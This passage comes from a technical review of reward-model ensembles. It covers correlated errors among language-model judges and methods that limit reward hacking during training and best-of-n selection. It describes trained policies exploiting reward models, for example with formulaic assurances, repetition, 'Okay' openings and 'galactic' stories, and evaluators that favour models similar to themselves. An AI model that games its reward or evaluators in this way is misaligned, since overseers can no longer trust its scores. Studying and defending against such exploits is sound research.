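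### Evaluators from different developers

Many developers now use general-purpose language models to judge answers, and judges from different companies can still make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 language models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, while random choice among the three wrong options would give 33 percent. Models agreed more often if they came from the same company or had the same architecture. More accurate models also agreed more often, even when they came from different companies. Some of this agreement may reflect tempting wrong options or mistakes in the answer key rather than anything the models inherited.

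Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine judges from seven model families on questions about whether one sentence follows from another. A hundred people had answered each question, and their majority verdict counted as correct. All nine judges were wrong on the same 51 of 1,000 questions, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. By a standard formula for correlated votes, the panel was equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. The figure was 2.0 when the judges compared pairs of answers, which is closer to what a reward model does. Even when all nine agreed, they were right only 91 percent of the time.

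In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) ran the closest recent counterpart to the seed experiments. They trained two judges from the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, changing only the training seed. The correlation between the two judges' errors was 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. Adding the second judge to the panel was equivalent to adding only 0.11 of an independent judge.

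Hossain and colleagues also found that judges from the same model family had more strongly correlated errors than judges from different families on one dataset, as the pretraining account predicts, but slightly less correlated errors on another. The strongest correlation was between three of the most capable models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and xAI's Grok 4.5. They were right on 91 to 93 percent of 400 pairs, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. Each made only about 30 errors, so a few mislabeled pairs could inflate this figure. But the correlation was 0.60 on a second dataset, where they made more errors and were right 71 percent of the time on average. On the 400 pairs, the errors of these and other leading models had a correlation of only 0.07 with those of small open models. Similar ability may therefore matter as much as a common origin, though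 Hossain and colleagues say their experiment doesn't identify the cause.

Correlated errors on a fixed test set don't show what happens when a search exploits them. Afrin and Shihab used the combined scores of five judges to choose one of 32 answers to each of 120 school math problems. The chosen answer was correct 10.0 percent of the time with the mean score and 10.8 percent with either the minimum or an uncertainty penalty, a difference of one problem. The small model that wrote the answers was right on only 3 percent of attempts, so the test could have missed a modest benefit from either method. In a separate audit, panels of four judges were equivalent to about 1.5 independent judges.

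Rentschler and Roberts (2026) ran a stronger test in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on school math problems without giving it the correct answers. The reward was the logarithm of the probability that an evaluator would answer "Yes" when asked whether a solution was correct. When the model evaluated itself, accuracy rose from about 30 percent to over 90 percent. With further training, the reward kept rising but accuracy collapsed. The solutions filled up with empty assurances that the answer was the only logical one, or repeated the answer many times.

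Rentschler and Roberts then averaged the rewards from four evaluators: the Qwen model itself, Meta's Llama 3.2, Hugging Face's SmolLM3, and Mistral and Nvidia's Mistral-Nemo. The rewards are logarithms of probabilities, so averaging them is already fairly pessimistic. If three evaluators give a solution a 99 percent chance of being correct and the fourth gives it 1 percent, the combined probability is 31 percent, compared with about 75 percent for an ordinary average. The reward was smoother than with one evaluator, but accuracy still collapsed late in training, as the policy found formulaic solutions that most evaluators rated highly. In the self-evaluation setup, showing the evaluator the correct answer for 1 percent of the problems largely prevented the collapse.

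## Why shared errors escape an ensemble, and what makes members differ

Averaging four evaluators didn't prevent the collapse that Rentschler and Roberts observed, because averaging doesn't reduce the error that all the evaluators share. It reduces only the part of each evaluator's error that is its own, and disagreement between evaluators measures only that part.

### The arithmetic of a shared error

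Write the error of member j on an answer as c + uⱼ, where c is common to all n members and the individual parts uⱼ are independent of c and of one another. Suppose each member's error has variance σ² and any two members' errors have correlation ρ. Then c has variance ρσ² and each uⱼ has variance (1 − ρ)σ². Averaging leaves c as it is and divides the variance of the individual part by n:

variance of the mean's error = σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

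The answer's true value and c are the same in every member's score, so they cancel when we compare the scores. Only the uⱼ remain:

expected disagreement = σ²(1 − ρ)

(Afrin and Shihab, who derive both formulas, have an extra factor of (n − 1)/n in the second because they divide by n when computing the variance.) The table gives the square roots of these quantities for σ = 1:

| Correlation ρ | Error of the mean, 5 members | Error of the mean, 100 members | Disagreement |
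|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| 0.3 | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.84 |
| 0.6 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.63 |
| 0.9 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.32 |

With five members whose errors are independent, the disagreement is more than twice the mean's error. When the correlation between their errors, ρ, is 0.9, the disagreement is only a third of the mean's error. At ρ = 0.6, adding 95 members helps much less than keeping five and lowering ρ to 0.3.

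Dividing σ² by the variance of the mean's error gives n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ), the number of independent members that would do equally well. This number stays below 1/ρ however large n becomes. The nine judges Kohli tested had an average error correlation of 0.39, so they were equivalent to only 2.2 independent judges, and any panel of similar judges is limited to about 2.6. Groups of five from the same panel were already equivalent to 1.96 on average.

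ρ is an average over answers, and the models share more of their error on some answers than on others. If ρ were the same for every answer, a developer could correct for it with a larger coefficient. At ρ = 0.9, multiplying the disagreement by three would give about the right size of error. Suppose instead that five models all overrate a long, confident answer by about 2 points, with a spread of 0.1, while their errors on an answer in a rare language center on zero with a spread of 1. Their mean score is off by 2 on the long answer and typically by about 0.45 on the rare-language answer, yet they disagree ten times as much about the rare-language answer. A penalty on disagreement then steers the policy toward the long answer, which has the larger error, and a larger coefficient strengthens this effect.

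A search magnifies whatever error averaging leaves. If the errors have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, Afrin and Shihab prove that the best of K answers to a prompt, chosen by the mean score, is overrated on average by at most

√(2v · log K)

where v is the variance of the mean's error (this leaves out any constant that the members add to all answers to that prompt). For 1,000 answers and five members with σ = 1, the limit is 1.7 points if the errors are independent and 3.6 points if ρ is 0.9. A hundred members would lower the first limit to 0.4, but the second only to 3.5.

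### Why the scores can't reveal it

No statistic computed from the members' scores can detect the shared error c. Afrin and Shihab prove this by adding an arbitrary amount h, which can differ between answers, to each answer's true quality and subtracting it from every member's error. The shared error changes, but the scores stay the same, and so do their variance, minimum and every other statistic. This is why we couldn't tell from the scores of answer C in the earlier five-model example whether it was overrated.

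Measuring the shared error therefore requires information from outside the ensemble, such as scores from another judge. However, if we subtract the judge's score from each member's score, the judge's error enters every difference and looks exactly like an error that the members share. If the judge's error has variance τ², the shared variance looks larger by τ².

Using two outside judges solves the problem if their errors are independent. Researchers can measure the members' errors against each judge and take the covariance of the two sets of measurements, in which the judges' own errors average out. In a simulation by Afrin and Shihab, the result was within 0.002 of the correct value, 0.625, however noisy the judges were. Suitable real judges are harder to find. When Afrin and Shihab compared two from different model families, the rank correlation between their scores was 0.42 on school math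 problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. The negative correlation means the two judges tended to rank answers to the open-ended prompts in opposite orders, so they can't both have been close to the truth.

Math problems have answer keys, so one of the two outside sources can be exact. But 80 problems were still far too few, because the allowance for sampling error was about 0.61, while the variance the team was trying to measure was around 0.017. Afrin and Shihab estimate that a useful measurement would need about 100,000 pairs of answers.

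### What a growing ensemble converges to

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, by Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues at Apple, analyzes the effect of adding members to an ensemble. It treats the reward models as independent draws from a distribution of possible training runs. Let r̄ be the average reward over that distribution. As the number of members n grows, the true reward earned by a policy trained on the ensemble's mean approaches that of a policy trained on r̄, and the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. The favorable result for unbiased proxies mentioned earlier is the case in which r̄ equals the true reward. If r̄ is biased, the policy trained on the ensemble converges to one that exploits the bias.

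The proof has two steps:

1. If two policies train on different rewards with the same KL weight β, their true rewards differ by at most a constant times the typical difference between the two rewards on the starting policy's answers.
2. The mean of n independent runs typically differs from r̄ by an amount proportional to 1/√n.

In the worst case, the constant in the first step contains the factor e^(2M/β)/β, where M is the largest possible score. For scores between −3 and 3, this factor is about 400 at β = 1 and about 10²⁷ at β = 0.1. The actual constant may be far smaller, but a developer can't use the theorem to calculate how many members an ensemble needs. The paper also doesn't test ensembles experimentally.

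If every ensemble member starts from the same pretrained network and learns from the same comparisons, r̄ is the average over random seeds for that network and those comparisons. Adding members brings the ensemble closer to this average but doesn't change the average. Changing r̄ requires training the members differently, for example by starting them from different pretrained networks.

### How damage grows with the error

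The same paper derives how much harm a biased reward does. By the earlier formula for KL-penalized training, overrating an answer by N multiplies its probability by e^(N/β) before rescaling. Overrating every answer equally therefore does no harm, but overrating some more than others does harm that grows exponentially with both the size of the error and 1/β.

For example, suppose 0.1 percent of the starting policy's answers are bad, with a true value of −1, and the rest have a true value of 0. The reward model overrates the bad answers by N and scores the other answers correctly.

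| Overrating N | KL weight β | Bad answers after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.1% |
| 2 | 0.4 | 1.2% |
| 2 | 0.2 | 13% |
| 3 | 0.2 | 96% |
| 2 | 0.1 | 96% |

In this example, lowering the KL weight from 0.2 to 0.1 increases the loss as much as raising the error from 2 to 3. The loss can't exceed 1 point, so it grows exponentially only while bad answers are rare.

Now suppose that N depends on the training run and is 1 or 3 with equal probability. At β = 0.2, a policy trained on a single reward model is either almost unharmed or nearly useless, and 48 percent of its answers are bad on average. With a large ensemble, N settles at 2 and the share falls to 13 percent, but adding more members won't lower it further.

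### Where shared errors come from

Anything the members have in common can give them a common error. Suppose σ² is 1, and that the raters' own biases contribute 0.2 of it, accidents in the particular comparisons 0.2, pretraining 0.3 and the fine-tuning seed 0.3. Five members would then have these errors:

| What differs between members | ρ | Error of the mean | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning seed | 0.7 | 0.87 | 0.55 |
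| Seed and pretraining | 0.4 | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| Seed, pretraining and comparisons | 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.89 |

The numbers are invented, and nobody has measured all these shares for a real reward model. But experiments have found errors from each source.

Pretraining's influence is visible even before reward training. The earlier formula for KL-penalized training gives the reward that would turn one language model into another. Up to a constant, this reward is proportional to the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' probabilities for an answer. Christian and colleagues computed it for every pairing of the Llama 3 and Gemma 2 chat models they studied, which had 1 to 70 billion parameters, and weighted the result so that very improbable words wouldn't dominate. When the models were asked what the greatest thing ever is, the reward for turning Gemma into Llama was higher for "Freedom" than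 for "Love" in all 21 pairings, and the gap mostly grew with model size. Larger base models may therefore pass on stronger preferences.

Training on more comparisons weakens this inheritance but doesn't reliably remove it. Christian and colleagues also examined two public reward models, one based on Llama and one on Gemma, that had learned from more than 630,000 comparisons. The two still differed strikingly. The models' training method was designed to preserve the base model's ability to generate text, and it may have preserved the base model's preferences too.

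Reward models with different bases can share an error because they were trained on the same comparisons. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested four reward models built on Gemma and Llama, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, all trained on the public Skywork collection of comparisons. The team used a language model to rewrite answers so that they contained more of one feature, such as length, jargon or vagueness, while changing as little else as possible. Reward models and people then chose between the versions. For jargon and vagueness, the four reward models disagreed with the human majority more than half the time on average.

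A sample of 2,500 comparisons from Skywork suggests one cause. When only one of two answers had a given feature, annotators had preferred that answer 54.4 percent of the time if the feature was jargon and 65.5 percent if it was a list or similar formatting. On the rewritten answers, the five features had an average correlation of +0.36 with a reward model's choices and −0.12 with people's. Reward models can evidently turn a slight imbalance in the labels into a strong preference, and nothing in those labels would make the members of an ensemble trained on them differ in that preference.

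A second dataset would expose imbalances that are accidents of the first, but imbalances that come from the raters would recur in any data collected from similar people. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) counts sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) among the problems that come from people themselves and that labeling instructions often don't cover. It considers excessive length and formatting habits easier to detect and correct.

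The preference for confident wrong answers that Fein and colleagues found may also be of this kind. All five of their reward models showed it. Three came from the same training pipeline, but the other two had different developers, so a single base model or dataset is unlikely to explain the preference.

### Mistakes common to different developers' models

If pretraining is a large source of shared error, combining models from different developers should help. Several groups have measured how much these models' mistakes overlap. Most used questions with known answers, so the results concern general-purpose language models and apply to reward models only indirectly.

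Kim and colleagues estimated what predicts shared errors among 349 models on a public leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent expected by chance. Sharing a developer added 6.6 percentage points to this rate, and sharing an architecture added 7.6. On a second leaderboard with 71 models, sharing a developer added only 2.2 points, while an increase of one standard deviation in either model's accuracy added about 5.5.

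A model's brand also doesn't always show its origin. On the second leaderboard, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9 percent of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure that corrects for accuracy, since two accurate models agree often even if their mistakes are unrelated:

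similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is the probability that two models pick the same option when each picks according to its own probabilities. If both give the correct option an average probability of 70 percent and there are four options, chance agreement is 0.7² + 0.3²/3 = 0.52. An observed agreement of 0.76 would give a similarity of 0.5.

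The team sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Question difficulty explained little of this trend, which was stronger among models trained to follow instructions.

Evaluators can also favor models similar to themselves. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge free-form answers without an answer key. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen model marked 71 percent of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67 percent of a large Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice versions of the questions, with 51 percent correct against the small Qwen model's 41 percent. All nine judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, even after a correction for accuracy. In training, this bias would reward a policy for mistakes that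 its evaluator also makes. An ensemble's members should therefore differ from the policy as well as from one another.

Even an accurate value of ρ can make an ensemble look safer than it is. Taking the minimum of the members' scores fails only when every member overrates the answer, so its safety depends on how often they all do so together. Chen (2026) proves in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that correlations between pairs don't determine this rate. For example, three models can each be wrong half the time, with no correlation between any two. All three then fail together on a quarter of the questions if the number of wrong models is always odd, but never if it is always even.

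Chen tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 competition math problems. All 67 failed on 17 of them, or 5.2 percent. A statistical model fitted to the correlation between each pair of models predicted that all would fail on 2.3 percent. Unanimous failure was apparently about twice as common as the pairwise correlations implied, though the rate is uncertain with only 17 such problems (95 percent interval 3.0 to 8.1 percent).

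### Ways to make members differ

In T5 experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues, pretraining reward models separately made them differ and usually improved ensembles of them. But this requires a full pretraining run for every member, which few developers would pay for at current model sizes.

Using base models that other companies have pretrained is much cheaper, but it may reduce the correlation only a little. In Chen's data, errors on a mixed set of questions had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.46 between families. By the formula above, this difference would reduce the error of a five-member mean by about 5 percent. On a harder benchmark, the correlations were 0.40 and 0.38.

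Kohli found a similarly small difference on questions about whether one sentence follows from another, and in each of the three most correlated pairs of judges, the two came from different companies. Keeping only the best judge from each of the seven families reduced the panel from the equivalent of 2.2 independent judges to 1.9, because the best judges tended to fail on the same hard items. Mixing families had a larger advantage when the judges compared pairs of answers.

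Some direct evidence suggests that mixing base networks helps ensembles of reward models. *BaseReward* (2025) added a reward model based on a text-only Qwen network to an ensemble based on two networks that process both images and text. Average accuracy on text rose from 80.7 to 82.7 percent. The new member had trained only on text, so it may have helped because it specialized in the task rather than because it made different errors. Higher test accuracy also doesn't show how the ensemble would perform when a policy is optimized against it.

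Another option is to train each member on a different set of comparisons. Gleave and Irving gave each member a random half of their data, but disagreement between members still predicted error only weakly. Random halves share any dataset-wide bias, and each member learns from fewer examples.

Deliberate changes to the training data can do more. Bharadwaj and colleagues added comparisons in which the version with extra jargon, length or another such feature loses. This lowered the rate at which a reward model contradicted the human majority from 39.4 to 32.5 percent, and halved the difference between how often models and people preferred the altered versions. Adding such comparisons reduces the shared error, but only for features that somebody has already identified. Training only some members on the corrected data might reveal a shared bias by making the members disagree, although the team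 didn't test this.

Members that share a base model can still differ widely if they learn different targets. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) trained eight reward models from one 8-billion-parameter Llama network, adding each to bring the ensemble's votes closer to the split among human raters. The eight models ranked answers in clearly different ways. But this disagreement reflects differences in the raters' tastes, which an uncertainty penalty shouldn't target.

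A training loss can also push members apart, like the one Zhai and colleagues used on their adapters, but more disagreement isn't necessarily more informative. At σ = 1, ρ = 0.9 and n = 5, adding independent random noise of variance 0.9 to each member's scores would raise the disagreement from 0.32 to 1.00 and the mean's error from 0.96 to 1.05. The disagreement would then be about as large as the error, but it would contain no new information about which answers are overrated. A diversity loss improves on noise only if it makes members differ mainly where they are likely to be wrong. Penalizing aligned gradients in Q-functions came close to doing this, because the networks still had to agree on recorded actions.

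Ensembles usually save memory by having their members share more of the network. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025), ten separate reward models based on a 2-billion-parameter Gemma network would have taken about 90 gigabytes. Freezing the network and training only ten output heads reduced this to 9.34 gigabytes. Each head has only 2,048 weights of its own, and all ten miss anything the frozen network fails to represent.

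Two studies found little benefit from keeping the same members and changing how their scores are combined. In a test with five judges, Afrin and Shihab gave less weight to those whose errors correlated most with the others'. This gained one math problem over the plain average, no more than taking the minimum score had. Kohli compared his panels with simulated panels of equally accurate but independent judges. The best stable weighting method closed at most 11 percent of the accuracy gap between the real and simulated panels, even when it could use correct answers to set the weights.

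People seem to judge more independently than language models do. Kohli estimates that ten human annotators are worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent ones, about twice the figure for his nine models. But he counted an annotator as wrong when they differed from the majority of a hundred annotators on the same question, so a bias that most people share would not count as an error.

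## Penalties that do not rely on disagreement

If every member of an ensemble makes the same error, comparing their scores won't reveal it, but other signs might. The answer may be unusual, training may have made it far more likely, or the same habit may recur across many answers. A penalty can respond to any of these signs with a single reward model. The last-layer uncertainty estimates described earlier do this to some extent, because they measure how far an answer's features are from the training data.

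### Prediction error as a warning

*From Curiosity to Caution* adapts a technique that helps reinforcement learners explore. In *random network distillation*, a small network learns to predict the output of another network in the states an agent has visited. Its predictions are poor in unfamiliar states, and the agent gets a bonus for going there. The new method, called *caution*, subtracts the prediction error instead of adding it. Training takes three steps:

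1. Sample answers to ordinary prompts from the policy. Nobody has to label them.
2. Pass each answer through the first ten layers of the reward model and record the resulting features T. The reward model itself doesn't change.
3. Train a separate, lightweight network to produce features P that match T, by minimizing the squared distance ‖P − T‖².

The error is small on answers like those in the sample and tends to be larger on others, because training never corrected the network there. To choose among n new answers, the method picks the one with the highest

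r − λ‖P − T‖²

after putting rewards and errors on a common scale. Computing the error takes about as much work as computing the reward.

The team tested this with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model as the policy and a small open reward model. They trained the predictor only on answers to GSM8K, a set of school math problems, and also tested it on the harder problems of MATH-500 and the varied reasoning tasks of BIG-Bench Hard. The table shows the percentage of correct answers at the best value of n and at n = 512:

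| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3, then 71.5 | 11.5, then 8.5 | 17.3, then 1.7 |
| Reward model and penalty | 82.6, then 81.1 | 12.3, then 10.1 | 18.5, then 11.0 |
| Penalty alone | 81.3, then 80.3 | 13.6, then 11.9 | 22.9, then 22.1 |

On GSM8K, the penalty prevented most of the decline. However, at n = 512, using the penalty alone to pick the answer with the most predictable features scored within a point of combining it with the reward. Most of the benefit therefore came from preferring typical answers.

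On BIG-Bench Hard, choosing answers by the reward model's scores lowered accuracy to 1.7 percent as n grew, so the highest scores went almost entirely to wrong answers. Had the scores been unrelated to correctness, accuracy would have stayed level, as it does with random choice. *From Curiosity to Caution* attributes the drop to superficial signs of quality, which dominate the reward model's scores when problems are much harder than its training data. Combining those scores with the penalty recovered part of the lost accuracy.

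This makes λ hard to choose. In the experiments, λ is a mixing weight, where 0 means the reward alone and 1 means the penalty alone. Weights of 0.6 to 0.8 worked best on GSM8K, while the penalty alone was better on the other two benchmarks. To choose λ for a new task, a developer would need to know how reliable the reward model is on that task, and knowing this would make the penalty much less necessary.

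Two examples suggest that the penalty partly detects answers in the wrong format. The instructions asked for the final number after four hash marks. For a problem about laundry, the reward model ranked a long, incorrect solution without this ending first among 1,000 answers. With the penalty, the solution dropped to 996th. For another problem, a short, correct answer with the proper ending rose from 976th to first. The paper notes that most answers to the easier problems contain the right result but some don't follow the format, and that the penalty filters those out. Part of the gain on GSM8K may therefore come from checking the format, which a few lines of code could do.

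### Choosing what to predict

In the original form of random network distillation, the target network has random weights. On GSM8K, this version did much worse than the one that uses the reward model's features. At n = 512 and a weight of 0.8, accuracy was 74.9 percent with random targets, 81.0 percent with the reward model's features, and 71.2 percent with the reward model alone. Random features respond to many differences between texts that have nothing to do with the task. The reward model's features are more relevant, but the prediction error can't reveal a flaw that those features don't reflect. Output heads on a shared network have the same limitation.

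A predictor with the reward model's full architecture reached about half the training loss of a lightweight one (0.127 against 0.242) but gave lower accuracy at the largest n (80.2 percent against 82.2). *From Curiosity to Caution* attributes the lower accuracy to the larger network also reproducing the features of unusual answers. Training loss is therefore a poor guide to which predictor to use, and a developer would have to compare them on examples of reward hacking.

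The paper also proves that caution helps in a simple linear setting. Each answer is a list of numbers drawn from a normal distribution, with some familiar directions and some unfamiliar ones. The true reward depends only on the familiar part. The learned reward is correct there but adds a false term that depends on the unfamiliar part. If the false term's spread is s times the true reward's, ordinary best-of-n achieves a fraction

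1 / √(1 + s²)

of the true reward that a perfect selector would get. This is 71 percent for s = 1 and 32 percent for s = 3, whatever the value of n.

The predictor and its target are both linear maps with random starting weights. Training on familiar answers changes the predictor's weights only in familiar directions, much as it did for the output heads on a fixed network, so the error on a new answer is roughly proportional to the length of its unfamiliar part. With a large enough λ, the penalty outweighs anything the false term can add, and the penalized score is approximately a lower bound on the true reward. As n grows, the loss compared with a perfect selector stays below a constant, while the best available reward keeps rising in proportion to √(log n). The share of the best available reward obtained by selecting on the penalized score therefore approaches 100 percent.

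This result is weaker than it may seem. In the linear setting, best-of-n is inefficient but never gets worse as n grows, so the theorem doesn't cover the decline that the method is meant to prevent. The theorem is also about random targets, the version that did poorly in the experiments. And n can need to be very large before the choice gets close to the limit. Suppose there are a hundred unfamiliar directions, only one of them misleads the reward model, and s = 1. With the smallest λ that the theorem allows, the penalized choice achieves about 63 percent of the possible reward at realistic values of n, compared with 71 percent for ordinary best-of-n, because the penalty also applies to the 99 harmless directions and so adds noise to the ranking.

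### Limiting how much more likely an answer becomes

An exploit that is rare among the starting policy's answers does little damage until optimization makes it common. A developer can therefore limit how much more likely optimization makes any answer, without examining the answer.

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) uses this idea to explain why best-of-n gets worse as n grows. Let ε² be the reward model's average squared error on the starting policy's answers. Best-of-n makes any answer at most n times as likely, so the average squared error among the winners is at most nε², and their root-mean-square error is at most √n·ε. For example, if a reward model overrates one answer in 10,000 by 1 point, enough to rank it first, and is otherwise exact, then ε is 0.01. A single sample is almost never the overrated answer, but 10,000 samples include it 63 percent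 of the time, and best-of-n then selects it.

A small n avoids such answers but may also miss the good ones. Huang and colleagues prove that, because of this tradeoff, even the ideal n can leave a loss proportional to ε^(2/3). The loss that no method can avoid in the worst case is proportional to ε. If ε is 0.001, the two losses are 0.01 and 0.001, before other factors.

Their method, *inference-time pessimism*, closes this gap by replacing the KL divergence with the chi-squared divergence, which is half the average of (ratio − 1)² over the starting policy's answers. The ratio is an answer's new probability divided by its old one. The two divergences are similar for small changes, but chi-squared grows much faster for large ones. If half of the policy's answers contain a list, making all of them contain one gives a divergence of 0.69 under KL and 0.5 under chi-squared. Turning a one-in-a-thousand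 answer into the only answer gives 6.9 under KL and about 500 under chi-squared.

The best policy under a chi-squared penalty of weight β multiplies each answer's probability by

max(0, (r − c)/β)

where the constant c makes the probabilities sum to 1. The multiplier grows in proportion to the reward instead of exponentially. In the earlier example of KL-penalized training, 0.1 percent of the starting policy's answers were bad, and overrating them by 3 points raised their share to 96 percent at β = 0.2. With a chi-squared penalty of the same weight, their share would be 1.1 percent.

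The procedure requires no retraining. It samples n answers, calculates c from their scores, and goes through the answers one at a time, accepting each with a probability proportional to its multiplier. It returns the first answer accepted. A larger n only brings the result closer to the intended distribution, so the guarantee doesn't weaken as n grows. With the right β, the loss is within a constant factor of the unavoidable loss. The right β depends on ε and on how well the starting policy covers good answers, neither of which a developer usually knows.

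The experiments used Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model, with four reward models and three benchmarks. With the weakest reward model, best-of-n at n = 8,192 lowered accuracy on GSM8K by 5.6 percent relative to a random answer, while inference-time pessimism raised it by 0.9 percent. With the strongest, best-of-n raised accuracy by 13.1 percent and inference-time pessimism by 12.4 percent. Inference-time pessimism had the higher average in eight of the twelve combinations of reward model and benchmark, though often by less than the margin of error. The comparison also favored inference-time pessimism, because Huang and colleagues chose the best β but kept n fixed at a large value.

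Block later co-wrote a partial defence of best-of-n, *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026). They point out that best-of-n with a well-chosen n mostly outperformed the chi-squared method in practice. They measure success by win rate, the chance that an answer beats one from the starting policy. If the reward model ranks typical pairs well, best-of-n with the right n is optimal by this measure, while the chi-squared method can be far from optimal. This is because the chi-squared multipliers depend on the size of the scores as well as the order of the answers, while win rate depends only on the order.

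Best-of-n still fails when n is too large, so Sriraman and Block propose penalizing only the part of an answer's new probability that exceeds M times its probability under the starting policy. A policy that stays within this limit can score no higher than one that picks at random from the top 1/M of the starting policy's answers, as ranked by the reward model. With M = 100, an exploit that appears in one in 10,000 of the starting policy's answers would make up at most 1 percent of the new policy's output, however many samples the developer drew.

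These limits work even if nothing in the reward model's features reveals the error. But they treat all rare answers with the same score alike. If the rare answers in the chi-squared example had really been worth their high scores, the policy would still have given them only 1.1 percent of the time. *From Curiosity to Caution* criticizes the chi-squared method as too conservative for this reason. A penalty on individual answers can be high for one rare answer and low for another. Neither approach helps much against a habit that is already common, such as writing lists in the example above, because the policy only has to double its frequency to make it universal.

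### Staying within the reward model's training text

A reward model may be accurate on some text that the starting policy rarely writes and inaccurate on some that it often writes. Behavior-supported policy optimization (BSPO), which Dai and colleagues compared with ensembles, therefore uses the reward model's own token probabilities to limit the policy to text like the reward model's training data. Write p(a | s) for the probability that the reward model gives token a after text s. The value function trains on the target

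- r + γ · (expected value of the next token), the usual target, if p(a | s) > 0
- the lowest possible value, otherwise

The rule gives the lowest value to any token that the data don't support, even if the reward model would score the finished answer highly. It doesn't change the values of supported tokens for a policy that uses only those tokens. By contrast, a KL penalty or an ensemble penalty also lowers the scores of some familiar, good answers. Dai and colleagues prove that, under idealized conditions, training with the rule improves the policy until it is the best one that uses only supported tokens.

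The theory separates tokens with zero probability from the rest, but a language model rarely assigns any token a probability of exactly zero, so the practical version uses the small cutoff mentioned earlier. When ordinary PPO began to overoptimize, the number of tokens below the cutoff in each answer rose sharply, while under BSPO it stayed low. BSPO also avoided overoptimization at KL distances where policies trained with KL penalties of various strengths had already begun to get worse. The region where the reward model is accurate evidently extends further from the starting policy in some directions than in others.

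Checking one token at a time can miss answers that consist entirely of permitted tokens but are unlike anything in the training data. Repetitive answers may be an example, because language models tend to predict that a phrase will occur again once it has occurred several times in a row, so each repeat could pass the test. Unfamiliar prompts are a different problem. Dai and colleagues point out that the reward model may be unable to judge any answer to such a prompt reliably.

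### Penalties written during training

Some exploits are harmless in a single answer but become a problem when repeated across many. For example, a counselor who begins most replies with "Okay" sounds mechanical, even though any one of those replies would be fine. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas et al., 2026) uses a language model to look for such habits while the policy is training.

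Their method, Dynalize, keeps a list of penalties and updates it every five training steps:

1. A large language model, GLM 5.2, reads 32 recent answers to 16 prompts, together with their rewards.
2. It looks for flaws in the answers that scored above the average for their prompt, since those are the ones that training reinforces.
3. It can propose a new penalty, with a description precise enough to check on one answer, if the flaw appears in answers to at least two prompts.
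4. A further check rejects the proposal if an existing penalty already covers the behavior.

A smaller model then checks every new answer against the whole list of penalties, and each match lowers the reward by 0.5. A penalty is removed when the policy no longer triggers it.

The team, most of whom work at the health company Sword Health, trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model for 200 steps on each of two tasks. In the first, the model replied to patients in counseling, and the reward model had learned from the preferences of clinical psychologists. In the second, it wrote short stories. Separate benchmarks scored quality from 1 to 6 for counseling and from 0 to 100 for stories. The end score is the average over the last 50 steps.

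| Task and method | Best benchmark score | Benchmark score at the end | Reward at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counseling, reward model alone | 3.69 | 3.39 | 1.00 |
| Counseling, Dynalize | 3.92 | 3.84 | 0.92 |
| Stories, reward model alone | 58.9 | 56.0 | 12.19 |
| Stories, Dynalize | 62.1 | 60.8 | 10.93 |

Training on the reward model alone gave higher rewards but worse results. The share of counseling replies that began with "Okay" rose from almost zero to about 60 percent, and by the end nearly every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. Habits also spread to the policy's reasoning, which the reward model never scored. The share of reasoning traces that named the online forum that the story prompts came from rose from 1 to 59 percent.

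Baldo and colleagues then tried to repair the reward model itself. They started with the original set of about 30,000 comparisons and added about 15,000 in which the losing answer had one of the discovered flaws. The new reward model was about as accurate on test data as the old one (78.6 percent versus 78.5). But when they trained a policy on it, the benchmark score again rose and then fell, and most of the flaws that Dynalize found this time were new. Correcting known biases evidently left others for the policy to exploit, which is a reason to keep monitoring during training even with a corrected reward model.

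The evidence for Dynalize comes from language models rather than people. GLM 5.2 wrote the penalties, simulated the patients and judged the results, so its ratings might be biased toward its own criteria. Two other models also scored Dynalize higher on the same counseling conversations, by 0.46 and 0.64 points compared with GLM 5.2's 0.45, but they might share its biases. About half of the lead came from one of the benchmark's five criteria, natural and unformulaic language. The lead on clinical accuracy was 0.19 points.

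Dynalize also cannot act until a habit has appeared, and a late penalty may have little effect. As in GRPO, a penalty that applies to every answer in a group cancels out. If nearly every story already contains "galactic", few groups include a story without it that training could reinforce.

### Good answers that look strange and bad ones that look normal

All these methods check for something easier to detect than a wrong score, such as unusual text, but the two do not always coincide. In the results Dai and colleagues reported, the reward model was clearly less accurate on unfamiliar text but still ranked more than half of those pairs correctly, so a rule that excludes such text also excludes some answers that deserved their scores. On familiar text, where BSPO does nothing, the model still ranked about one pair in four incorrectly.

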